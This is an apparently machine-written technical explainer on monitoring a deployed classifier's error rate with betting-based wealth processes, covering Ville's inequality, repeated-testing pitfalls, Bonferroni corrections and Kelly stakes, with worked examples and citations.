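# Monitoring a deployed model's risk with wealth processes

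## Monitoring a deployed model's loss and the problem of repeated checks

Risk monitoring means tracking a machine learning model's errors after its release and raising an alarm when they become too frequent. Before release, developers test the model on data that they hold back from training. After release, the data may change because a camera ages, the customers differ from those in the sample, or a disease begins to show new symptoms. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. Only some shifts ruin the model's accuracy, but they often do so without any outward sign. Responding to an alarm is also expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists halting the deployment and retraining the model as the likely responses, and in a factory an alarm may stop the production line. A useful monitor therefore has to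 detect real deterioration soon and avoid raising alarms while the model is still accurate.

### A classifier with a target

As an example, a classifier sorts photographs of machine parts into sound and defective. It got 5% of the parts wrong on validation data, and its operator will accept up to 10%. In use, it classifies one part at a time, an inspector then establishes the part's true label, and the monitor records a loss. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same order at each step.

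The loss, written *z*, is a number between 0 and 1 that scores one output. Here it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The current risk is the expected loss at the present step, given everything seen before it. For this classifier, that is the probability of an error on the next part. The monitor receives only the zeros and ones, not this probability. The target, *ε*, is the highest risk that the operator accepts, here 0.10. The monitor tests the claim that the current risk has been at or below 0.10 at every step.

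A false alarm is an alarm raised while that claim is still true. The operator chooses a false-alarm level *δ* in advance, such as *δ* = 0.01, to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Detection delay is measured from when the risk passes the target to when the alarm is raised. If the risk passes 10% at part 2,000 and the alarm comes at part 2,300, the delay is 300 parts.

This monitor should raise an alarm only when a shift pushes the risk above the 10% limit. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of sharp photographs and 32% of blurred ones, and one validation photograph in ten was blurred, which gives the validated risk of 5%. If the blurred share doubles to two in ten, the risk rises to 8%, and the shift is benign because the operator has no reason to act. At three in ten, the risk is 11% and the shift is harmful. A test for any change in the photographs would raise an alarm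 in both cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for alarms that distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and they measure harm by the increase in a loss that the user chooses. They usually set the limit at the validated risk plus a tolerance (here 5% plus 5 points would give the same 10%). Where the data drift, they test the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses since monitoring began, rather than the current risk.

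### What a guarantee from validation data covers

Validation can supply more than a point estimate. Suppose the 5% came from 1,000 independently sampled parts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent losses between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its expectation, and it gives an upper confidence bound on the risk:

observed average + √( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*) ).

With *n* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 points, so the operator can say with 99% confidence that the classifier's risk on such parts is at most 9.8%, just inside the target.

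*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses bounds of this sort to tune a model. The model outputs a set of candidate labels, and the procedure picks the smallest sets for which the upper confidence bound stays below the target. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the calibration data (the held-out labels used for tuning), the risk is at or below the target, however poor the underlying model. In the paper's simulations, about 1,000 calibration points were enough for a target of 0.1, and about 10,000 for a target of 0.001.

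The proof needs the risk to fall steadily as the sets grow. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) dropped that condition in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate setting of the model, such as the cutoff above which our classifier flags a part as defective, they test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the target. They keep the settings for which they can reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of settings tried.

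Both guarantees require later data to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so they do not cover a shift. The 9.8% figure applies to a stream in which one photograph in ten is blurred. Once three in ten are blurred, the risk is averaged over a different mixture, and the thousand old labels no longer bound it. A larger validation set would not help, since it would only tighten the bound around 5% while the classifier's risk was 11%. Timans and colleagues add that a model's success may cause a shift, because acting on its predictions changes the world its data come from. A factory that repairs the machines that caused the flagged defects will see different defects next month. Without further assumptions about how the data change, the operator needs new labels.

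### Why the loss needs a ceiling

The monitors discussed here require losses between 0 and 1 but assume nothing about how they are distributed within that range. Suppose instead that the loss is a repair bill with no upper limit, and that one part in 10,000 needs a million-dollar repair while the rest need none. The expected loss is 100 dollars per part, but a run of 1,000 parts has about a 90% chance of containing no such bill. The record is then all zeros, as it would be for a perfect model. Increasing the size of the rare bill raises the expected loss without limit but leaves that record unchanged. Bates and colleagues draw on a classical result that, for non-negative losses, no finite sample gives a non-trivial upper confidence bound on the mean without further restrictions on the distribution.

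If losses cannot exceed 1, rare events cannot hide a high risk. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the risk, and a risk above 0.10 requires losses above zero on more than 10% of predictions, which a monitor will see. A floor at zero is enough for evidence that a risk is too high, because large losses are improbable when the mean is low. Without the ceiling, though, there is no assurance that the risk is low, or that the monitor will notice when it is not. One alternative to a ceiling is to assume that very large losses are suitably rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer the bounded loss and consider the restriction minor, since many common losses are bounded anyway. They concede that squared error is bounded only when the quantity predicted is bounded, which may be a reasonable assumption for rainfall but is less so for financial losses.

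### Repeating a fixed-sample test

The obvious way to monitor the classifier is with a significance test. The operator decides beforehand to wait for 1,000 labels and then counts the errors. If the risk is exactly at the 10% target, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the operator raises an alarm when the error rate is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the target, or about 12.2%, about one in a hundred such tests gives a false alarm. Equivalently, the operator raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.01 or less. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many errors as were observed if the risk were at the target.

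If a classifier is clearly failing by the two-hundredth label, the operator won't want to wait for the thousandth. The operator therefore repeats the test after every label and stops at the first significant result. Each check alone has roughly a 1% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across all the checks is higher. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the p-value's guarantee requires a sample size fixed in advance, whereas here the data determine when sampling stops. If the checks continue indefinitely, most typical tests, including the t-test, are certain to produce a false rejection eventually.

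When the excess of errors over 10% is measured in standard deviations, the alarm line stays at 2.33 however many labels have arrived. For a classifier whose risk is exactly 10%, this standardized excess has nearly the same bell-shaped distribution after 100 labels as after 10,000. It barely changes between 1,000 and 1,001 labels, but its value after 10,000 labels is almost unrelated to its value after 100, because the later labels outnumber the earlier ones by about a hundred to one. Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore creates a nearly fresh chance of crossing the line, and if the stream never ends, a crossing will eventually occur.

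The false-positive rate climbs slowly because the opportunities for a false positive come so far apart. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) examines online experiments that compare two versions of a web page. It reports that stopping at the first significant p-value more than doubles the nominal false-positive rate for samples of around 10,000, and that the rate reaches 100% in the limit. It also shows a commercial dashboard for an experiment in which both versions were the same page. The displayed confidence that one version was better rose above the 95% line at one point, and a user who was watching would have declared a winner.

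A false alarm is certain when the classifier's risk is exactly at the target. If the true risk is still 5%, the observed error rate settles well below the alarm line and almost never crosses it in late checks. But the operator does not know the true risk, so a bound on false alarms has to hold for every risk up to 10%.

Testing each day's new labels separately does not solve the problem, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, considers a practitioner who checks a model daily and reacts to any p-value below 0.05. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of a year without one would be 0.95 to the power 365, less than one in a hundred million. Farran finds the same weakness in widely used drift-detection software. ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the length of its data window, limits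 the false-alarm probability within one window, but the number of implicit tests grows with the stream.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the effect in a small simulation. They drew independent zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a lower confidence bound on that mean, using the normal approximation at level *δ* = 0.1. A bound above 0.6 is a mistake, corresponding to a false alarm in a monitor whose target is 0.6. In the fixed-time version, they drew new data 100 times for each of 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000 and checked the bound once per draw. The error rate stayed at the prescribed 10%. In the continuous version, they drew 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations, recomputed the bound as data arrived, and counted a sequence as failed from its first mistake onwards. The share of failed sequences quickly passed 10%. A second lower bound, derived from betting, kept to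 the 10% in both versions. The draws were independent and their distribution did not shift, so the extra false alarms came from the repeated checking.

### Correcting for the number of checks

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the checks so that the shares add up to *δ*. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a monitor that does this by setting its alarm line for *δ* divided by the number of monitoring times. For 365 daily checks at *δ* = 0.01, the line rises from 2.33 to about 4.03 standard deviations. The operator must also choose the monitoring times in advance, and the guarantee does not cover checks after the last one.

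When a stream has no known end, the shares of *δ* must shrink from check to check. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules on the same zeros and ones. One gives the *i*-th check a share of *δ*/2^*i*, the other a share proportional to *δ*/*i*². With a check after every 25 observations, the halving schedule's lower bound did not converge to the true mean. Halving the share at every check raises the alarm line in proportion to √*i*, while the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√*i*, so the bound stays a little over 0.11 below the mean however much data come in. The second schedule's bound did converge, but it was looser than the betting-based bound at every sample size, and substantially looser when checks came after each observation.

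For the classifier, the second schedule would put the alarm line for the thousandth check at about 5.7 standard deviations, or 15.4% errors, compared with 12.2% for the single planned test. A classifier whose error rate had risen to 13% would go undetected for much longer, which statisticians call a loss of power. The Bonferroni correction loses power because it treats every check as a new risk of error, although the check after 1,001 labels uses nearly all the same data as the one before. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem when testing many neighbouring settings of a model, where the correction typically held the actual error rate far below the permitted one.

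### A game with a coin

An operator who wants to check a model after every label needs a score whose guarantee holds however often it is checked. A game of chance provides such a score. A player starts with a capital of 1 and, before each toss of a coin, stakes part of it on heads at even odds. The stake may depend on the past, meaning all the tosses so far, but not on the next toss. The definition of current risk uses "given the past" in the same sense, to mean that everything up to now is known but the next outcome is not.

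Suppose the player holds 4 and stakes 1 on heads, which has probability 0.4. The expected capital after the toss, given the past, is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. With a fair coin it would be 4. As long as heads is no more likely than tails, no stake can raise the expected next capital above the current capital. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

A stopping time is a rule for quitting that uses only what has already happened. Quitting when the capital reaches 10 is a stopping time, but quitting just before the first loss is not, because it requires knowing the next toss. If the capital cannot fall below zero, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the starting capital, so a player in an unfavourable game gains nothing on average by choosing when to leave. The standardised error count in the repeated test has no such bound, and an operator who waits for it to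 reach 2.33 will eventually see it do so.

In monitoring, a wealth process tracks the money of a gambler who bets on each new loss that the risk is above target. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares how probable the data are under two fully specified hypotheses and stops once the ratio is high or low enough to choose between them. If confidence bounds on the average risk hold simultaneously at all times, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the lower bound exceeds the target. Change-point detection looks for the moment at which the data changed. It usually limits false alarms by controlling the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm, rather than the probability that one ever occurs.

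## Betting against the claim that the risk is on target

If *z*_*t* is the loss at step *t*, the claim about the current risk is

E[ *z*_*t* | past ] ≤ *ε* for every step *t*,

and it is false if the current risk exceeds the target at even one step. The method by which Timans and colleagues test it needs only a bounded loss, a target and a false-alarm level. The operator does not have to say whether a shift will be sudden or gradual, or whether it will affect the photographs, the labels or both. The bound on false alarms holds for any number of labels, not only in the limit of very many. For someone who cannot predict how the data will change, this is the main argument for the method.

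### The wealth after each loss

The gambler starts with a capital of *M*_0 = 1. After *t* losses the wealth is

*M*_*t* = (1 + *λ*_1(*z*_1 − *ε*)) × … × (1 + *λ*_*t*(*z*_*t* − *ε*)).

The capital grows when the loss is above the target *ε*, shrinks when the loss is below it, and stays the same when the two are equal. A larger stake *λ*_*t* makes these changes larger. When the classifier gets a part right, the gambler loses a fraction *λ*_*t* × *ε* of the capital.

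The gambler must choose *λ*_*t* using only earlier losses and keep it within the range 0 ≤ *λ*_*t* < 1/*ε*. A negative stake would bet that the risk is below target. A stake of 1/*ε* would bet all the capital on the next loss, so a single correct answer would leave the gambler with nothing and no way to profit from later evidence. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

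For the parts classifier with its 10% target, suppose the gambler keeps to a constant stake of 2. A correct answer then multiplies the capital by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and an error multiplies it by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8. Timans and colleagues set *δ* = 0.1 in their experiments. That puts the alarm threshold at 10, low enough for a calculation by hand. The classifier errs on the second, fifth and sixth of ten parts:

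| Part | Loss | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.8 | 11.24 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.99 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.19 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.60 |

The monitor raises an alarm at the sixth part. With a constant stake, the final wealth depends only on the number of errors, but the alarm also depends on their order. If the three errors had come last, the wealth would have fallen to 0.21 over the seven correct answers and then risen to only 4.60, and the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

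Timans and colleagues also consider adding up the terms *λ*_*i*(*z*_*i* − *ε*) instead of multiplying the factors. The sum does not tend to rise when the claim is true, but it can fall below zero, and the bound they derive for it applies to one step at a time. The product always stays positive, which makes it possible to derive a bound that holds for all steps at once.

### Proof that the wealth is a supermartingale

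Just before the loss at step *t*, the gambler already knows the wealth *M*_*t*−1 and the stake *λ*_*t*. Only *z*_*t* is still uncertain, so

E[ *M*_*t* | past ] = *M*_*t*−1 × (1 + *λ*_*t*(E[ *z*_*t* | past ] − *ε*)).

If the claim is true, the expected loss minus *ε* is zero or negative. The stake is never negative, so the expected wealth at time *t*, given the past, is at most *M*_*t*−1. Wealth is therefore a supermartingale, and the limit on the stake keeps wealth from falling below zero.

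In the example, the game is fair when the risk is exactly 10%, because the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. At the validated risk of 5%, the expected factor is 0.9, so the gambler loses a tenth of the capital on average with each part.

### Ville's inequality

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ*. As Ramdas and colleagues recount, he called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with one unit is unlikely to ever win the casino's whole capital.

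The proof stops the game when the gambler's wealth first reaches 1/*δ*, as does the short version in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events. If that hasn't happened by some fixed step *N*, the game ends there. Quitting early is the same as staking zero from then on, which the rules allow because the decision to quit uses only past losses. The previous proof therefore still applies, so the gambler's expected wealth at step *N* is at most 1.

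By step *N*, the gambler either has reached the threshold, and holds at least 1/*δ*, or has not, and holds at least zero. So

1 ≥ expected capital at step *N* ≥ (1/*δ*) × P(wealth reaches 1/*δ* by step *N*).

Multiplying by *δ* shows that the probability of a crossing by step *N* is at most *δ*. This holds for every *N*, so the probability of ever crossing is also at most *δ*. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*δ* can therefore check it after every label, for as long as the model is in service, without the false-alarm probability exceeding *δ*.

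### The alarm threshold

With *δ* = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm once the gambler has multiplied the starting capital by 100. If the claim is true, at most one gambler in a hundred ever manages this. The probability that an alarm is right also depends on how often classifiers deteriorate, so it need not be 99%. If only one classifier in a thousand deteriorated, a thousand monitors might raise about ten false alarms and at most one justified alarm.

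The real probability of a false alarm is usually below *δ*. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. For an alarm threshold *b* and a run of *N* steps, they prove that

1 = *b* × P(alarm by step *N*) + *V* + *D* + *R*.

*V* is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the wealth exceeds *b* when it first crosses. *D* is the sum of the expected decreases in wealth before a crossing, and it is zero when the risk is exactly at the target. *R* is the expected wealth remaining on runs that have not crossed.

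In the example, if errors are independent and the risk is exactly 10%, the probability of an alarm within ten parts is 2.2%. The four terms are then 0.22, 0.12, 0 and 0.66. On an unlimited run, *R* also disappears because a constant stake of 2 eventually drives the wealth towards zero, leaving only the overshoot. An error can lift the wealth from just under 10 to just under 28, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is between 1/28, or 3.6%, and the permitted 10%.

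De la Peña and colleagues use such calculations to find alarm thresholds below 1/*δ* that still respect the false-alarm level. But when a claim allows many distributions, the lower threshold has to respect that level under all of them. The claim about the current risk allows losses that fluctuate around *ε* by tiny amounts. The overshoot then almost vanishes, and with a constant stake the false-alarm probability comes close to *δ*. An operator who wants protection against every kind of stream therefore cannot lower the threshold.

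The operator also has to choose *δ* before seeing any losses. The ten parts above raise an alarm at *δ* = 0.1 but not at *δ* = 0.05, where the threshold is 20. An operator who planned to use 0.05 but saw the wealth peak at 11.24 could announce an alarm at a level of 1/11.24, or about 0.09. Choosing the level this way would produce an alarm on any stream, since the operator could always set the threshold at the highest wealth recorded. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) makes the condition explicit by deriving Ville's inequality as the special case in which the level does not depend on the data.

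An alarm remains valid even if the wealth later falls, as it does after the sixth part, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches the threshold. The claim also covers every step, so one violation makes it false even if the classifier later recovers. Ramdas and colleagues accordingly define a sequential test as a sequence that starts at zero and may switch to one, but never switches back.

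For this purpose the monitor only has to store the highest wealth so far. That maximum is not a valid wealth process, because after a single part at a risk of 10% its expected value is already 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.18, while the gambler's expected capital is still 1. The current wealth measures how strong the evidence is now.

### Alarms before the risk passes the target

So far the bound covers only streams on which the claim is true throughout. Suppose the classifier's risk first passes 10% at part 2,000. The claim is then false for the stream as a whole, but the operator still wants protection from a false alarm at part 500.

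The same bound covers alarms before part 2,000. We can compare the real stream with a hypothetical one that has the same losses up to part 1,999 and no errors after that. The claim is true for the hypothetical stream, so the probability of any alarm on it is at most *δ*. The two streams are identical before part 2,000, so the probability of an alarm in that period is also at most *δ* on the real stream. In their experiments, Timans and colleagues count any alarm before the first violation as false.

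The bound on false alarms applies only until the risk first exceeds the target. If the risk exceeds the target for a single part and then returns to 5%, an alarm a month later does not count as false, even if most of the gambler's wealth came from luck.

### Losses that depend on one another

Neither proof assumes that the losses are independent. The first uses only the expected value of the next loss given the past, and the second uses only the result of the first. This matters in a factory, where one worn tool may produce a run of similar defects. Timans and colleagues present the weaker requirement as an advantage over the earlier work of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which assumes independent data.

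Dependence between errors affects what counts as a violation. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of parts in the long run, but its errors cluster, so the current risk is 50% immediately after an error. The claim is then false, and an alarm would be correct under the definition even though the long-run error rate is half the target. An operator who cares only about the long-run rate needs to test a claim about the running risk instead.

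### Monitoring many cutoffs at once

The classifier flags a part as defective if its score is at least the decision cutoff *ψ*, which the operator can change without retraining. A sound part with a score of 0.55 is wrongly flagged at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.6. One inspection therefore gives the loss at every cutoff, including those not in use.

Timans and colleagues run a separate wealth process *M*_*t*(*ψ*) for each candidate and keep the set

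*C*_*t* = { *ψ* : *M*_*t*(*ψ*) < 1/*δ* }.

If alarms are permanent, cutoffs can leave this set but never return. A steady size suggests that stable choices are still available. Timans and colleagues take an empty set as a sign that the model needs an update rather than a new cutoff.

For some models, the set of cutoffs not yet ruled out never becomes empty. A model that outputs a set of candidate labels can avoid every error by including all the labels, so the cutoff that includes them all is never ruled out, even though it is useless. The parts classifier has no cutoff that avoids every error, since a high one misses defects and a low one flags sound parts.

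The false-alarm bound applies to each cutoff separately, so the probability of ever losing a given safe cutoff from the set is at most *δ*. With 100 safe cutoffs and *δ* = 0.01, the set may still lose one of them on average, and the probability of losing at least one can be far above 1%. A Bonferroni correction would raise each alarm threshold from 100 to 10,000, which slows detection.

The bound also does not cover a cutoff that the operator picks from the set. Suppose the operator switches every morning to the cutoff with the lowest wealth. The lowest of a hundred wealths may be lowest by luck, and no single wealth process has tracked the losses of this policy. Timans and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee for such a policy without a correction for multiple testing.

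As a partial remedy, the operator can run one more wealth process on the losses from whichever cutoff is in use. Each morning's choice of cutoff depends only on the past, so the supermartingale argument from their first proof still applies, and the false-alarm bound covers the policy as a whole. An alarm would show that the policy's risk had exceeded the target, but it would not identify a better cutoff.

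### Silence is not a certificate

An operator who has heard no alarm cannot conclude that the risk is on target. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm, but not the probability of missing a risk that is off target. Suppose the classifier makes 15 errors in 100 parts. With a stake of 2, the wealth ends at 2.8^15 × 0.8^85, or about 0.03. If the risk stays at 15%, the wealth tends to shrink further, and the alarm may never sound.

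Timans and colleagues prove that an alarm is certain to occur eventually if the risk exceeds the target at all but finitely many steps. Their proof approximates the logarithm of each factor by *λ*(*z* − *ε*), which works only for small stakes. A constant stake of 2 is too large to detect an excess of five percentage points reliably, so the gambler needs a stake that adapts to the losses.

Low wealth doesn't prove that the model is safe either, since it may result from large bets rather than a good model. Exactly 10 errors in 100 parts would leave the gambler with about 0.00006, even though a 10% risk is the most the operator accepts. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same decay in a monitor that bets on a change in the model's inputs. Before a shift, every constant nonzero bet loses wealth at a rate proportional to its size.

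### The reversed bet

To certify that the risk is low, the gambler has to bet in the other direction. The reversed wealth is the product of the factors

1 + *λ*_*i*(*ε* − *z*_*i*),

which grows with correct answers. It tests the claim that the risk is above the target, and if that claim is true, the wealth has a probability of at most *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ*. Once it gets there, the operator can declare the risk to be at or below *ε*.

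An error must not make the factor negative, so the stake can now be at most 1/(1 − *ε*), or about 1.11 for a 10% target, compared with 10 for the original bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses both ranges of stakes to bet in both directions at once when estimating an unknown mean.

Certification takes time because one correct answer is weak evidence of low risk. With a stake of 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05, while an error multiplies it by 0.55. A classifier with a true risk of 5% typically needs about 280 labels to bring the wealth to 100.

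If the data never change, a certificate is permanent. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, test every setting of a model in this way as labels arrive. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every setting the procedure ever chooses has a risk within the target. If the risk can only fall as the setting rises, the procedure can choose an unsafe setting only by wrongly certifying the settings from there up to the boundary of safety, so a single error probability covers all its choices. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims for a similar guarantee and also examines whether the risks approach the target from below as data accumulate. A model whose risk stays far below the target may be more cautious than necessary.

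This assurance no longer holds if a shift can change the risk. The reversed bet then tests the claim that the risk is above the target at every step, and refuting that claim shows only that the risk was within the target at some step. A classifier could be certified on the first 280 parts and its risk could rise above the target at the next one.

### Adjusting the model instead of raising an alarm

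The difference *z* − *ε* can also serve to correct the model. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, propose rolling risk control for models that output prediction sets. In their method a larger *ψ* produces a larger set and a lower risk. After each loss, the method updates the setting by

*ψ*_*t* = *ψ*_*t*−1 + *γ*(*z*_*t*−1 − *ε*),

where *γ* is a small positive step size. With *ε* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.05, an error raises *ψ* by 0.045 and a correct answer lowers it by 0.005. Nine correct answers cancel one error.

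Adding up the updates shows why this controls the average loss:

average loss − *ε* = (final *ψ* − initial *ψ*) / (*γ* × number of steps).

If *ψ* stays within a range of width 1, the average loss over 1,000 steps is within 0.02 of the target, whatever shifts occur. For prediction sets, *ψ* stays in a limited range because a set that contains every label makes no errors, which brings *ψ* back down.

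Timans and colleagues read this rule as an implicit sequential test in which the gambler uses the accumulated evidence to adjust the model instead of comparing it with a threshold. The rule suits an operator who would rather accept vaguer predictions than halt operation. It requires that a larger *ψ* always lowers the risk, which the wealth process does not. It also raises no alarm when the model fails. If the classifier becomes useless, the prediction sets grow until they contain almost every label, and the average loss stays on target.

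A long-run average can also hide local failures. In experiments on real data, Feldman and colleagues controlled the rate of misses (cases in which the prediction set leaves out the true value) at 10%. But the misses came in runs, since a count of consecutive misses averaged more than the 1/9 expected from independent misses. In another experiment, the model estimated the distance to each point in an image. When the method controlled only the miss rate for the whole image, coverage at the centre fell below 60% at 17% of the steps. Controlling the loss at the centre as well reduced this to 9.9%.

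### Bets that are fair under a whole set of models

The claim that the risk is at most 10% allows the probability of the next error to be anything from 0 to 0.10 and to change at each step, so a valid bet must give the gambler no advantage under any of these values. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, study this requirement in general. They monitor models that predict what an autonomous agent will observe next. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm against that exact model would give the operator no new information. A robust model instead gives a set of plausible probability distributions for each history, and the monitor tests whether the true distribution lies outside that set.

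A bet assigns a payoff to each possible observation. It is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. In one example, an agent walks along a line, and the model puts the probability that a step succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. The model omits a wind that raises the true probability for steps to the right to 0.95. A bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip is fair, because its highest expected payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the agent always steps to the right in the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step on average, and the wealth reaches 20, the threshold for *δ* = 0.05, after about 67 steps. A riskier fair bet pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip. Its expected payoff in the wind is higher, about 1.12, but the first slip reduces the wealth to zero.

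Kurečka and colleagues also prove that using a betting monitor need not delay the alarm for a broad class of robust models, including those with an interval for each probability. For every monitor that stays within the false-alarm level, some betting monitor raises its alarm no later on any history consistent with the model.

This result strengthens the case for the wealth process of Timans and colleagues. When losses are either 0 or 1, their claim is an interval model in which the error probability lies between 0 and *ε*. A bet that pays more for an error than for a correct answer has its highest expected payoff when the error probability is *ε*. Scaling the bet up until that payoff equals 1 gives 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*) for some stake *λ* between 0 and 1/*ε*. A bet that pays more for a correct answer never pays more than 1, because the error probability may be zero, so a stake of zero does at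 least as well. The operator therefore loses no speed by using this form of bet for such losses. The theorem does not show which stakes would be fastest against an unforeseen shift.

The errors a monitor can detect also depend on the information it uses to bet. With the wind, the agent's steps to the right succeed 95% of the time and its steps to the left 55%. If it steps in each direction equally often, the average is 75%, the centre of the model's interval. A monitor that only compares outcomes with the predicted probabilities then cannot detect the error, but one that also uses the agent's position can. Similarly, a monitor of the classifier's total loss cannot detect a deterioration on blurred photographs if an improvement on sharp ones offsets it. That is acceptable if the operator's target concerns only the total loss, but an operator who cares about blurred photographs needs a separate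 wealth process for them.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of environment, model and error, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps each. When the model was correct, or its set contained the true environment, the false-alarm rate always stayed below the permitted 5%. Their own design, which spreads the capital over many betting rules, missed 5.0% of the runs in which an idealised monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm. Two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5% of these runs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) apply the same alarm at 1/*δ* to mathematical certificates for systems that behave randomly. They convert the observed states into scores and use those scores to bet that the system is violating its certificate.

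## How much to stake, and the comparison with Wald's sequential test

While the risk is on target, no permitted stake can make the expected wealth rise, so Ville's inequality gives the same bound on false alarms for every permitted stake. Once the risk is too high, the stake determines whether the wealth reaches the alarm threshold and how soon.

### Any stake fixed in advance is safe

The gambler may calculate each stake from earlier losses in any way, and may change the method halfway through. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, shows that the guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each stake before choosing the distribution of the next loss, as long as the expected loss stays at the value being tested. The paper also proves that, for bounded losses with a known mean, every non-negative process that starts at 1 and keeps a constant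 expected value is a product of the factors 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*) for some sequence of stakes. The only way to make a monitor of this kind faster is therefore to choose better stakes.

The target may also change from step to step. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, monitor a service in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. The service returns a set of candidate answers, and a miss occurs when the set omits the true answer. The operator may replace the model between questions. Each new configuration has its own allowance *b*, an upper bound on its miss rate, which replaces *ε*. The operator must fix the configuration, the allowance and the stake before the next question arrives. The wealth carries over from one model to the next. The bound on false alarms has a second term to account for allowances that are wrong by chance.

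A programming mistake can easily break this rule about timing. Suppose the monitor adds the newest loss to its running averages before computing the stake for that loss. With the adaptive rule described below, the first stake would be 1.11 if the first part were an error, which would double the wealth, and zero if it were not, which would leave the wealth at 1. At a risk of exactly 10%, the expected wealth after one part would be 1.1, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

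### The stake with the fastest growth

Since wealth is a product of factors, its logarithm is a sum. If errors are independent with a constant probability *p* and the stake is constant, the average term in this sum settles at

*g*(*λ*) = *p* ln(1 + *λ*(1 − *ε*)) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *λε*).

This is the growth rate, and after *t* parts the wealth is roughly e to the power *g* × *t*. John Kelly, who was studying communication channels, suggested choosing the bet that maximises it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

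*p*(1 − *ε*) / (1 + *λ*(1 − *ε*)) = (1 − *p*)*ε* / (1 − *λε*),

and solving for *λ* gives the Kelly stake,

*λ* = (*p* − *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *ε*)).

Suppose the classifier's risk is 20%, twice the target. The Kelly stake is then 0.1/0.09, or 10/9. An error doubles the wealth and a correct answer multiplies it by 8/9. On average, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9), or about 0.044, per part.

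Dividing the logarithm of the alarm threshold by the growth rate gives a first estimate of the time to an alarm. Thresholds of 10, 20 and 100 take about 52, 67 and 104 parts. Cutting the false-alarm level from 10% to 1% therefore only doubles the wait. The size of the violation matters much more, as these figures for a threshold of 20 show:

| True risk | Kelly stake | Factor after an error | Factor after a correct answer | Growth per part | Parts to reach 20 |
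|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.944 | 0.012 | 245 |
| 0.20 | 1.11 | 2 | 0.889 | 0.044 | 67 |
| 0.30 | 2.22 | 3 | 0.778 | 0.154 | 20 |

For small violations, the growth rate is close to (*p* − *ε*)² / (2*ε*(1 − *ε*)), so halving the excess *p* − *ε* makes the wait almost four times as long.

These times are first-order estimates that apply when the risk has been at the stated level since the first part, and they ignore the overshoot. At a risk of 20%, an error doubles the wealth, so the wealth at the alarm is between 20 and 40. The true average time is therefore between 67 and 83 parts, and the standard deviation across individual runs is roughly 60 parts.

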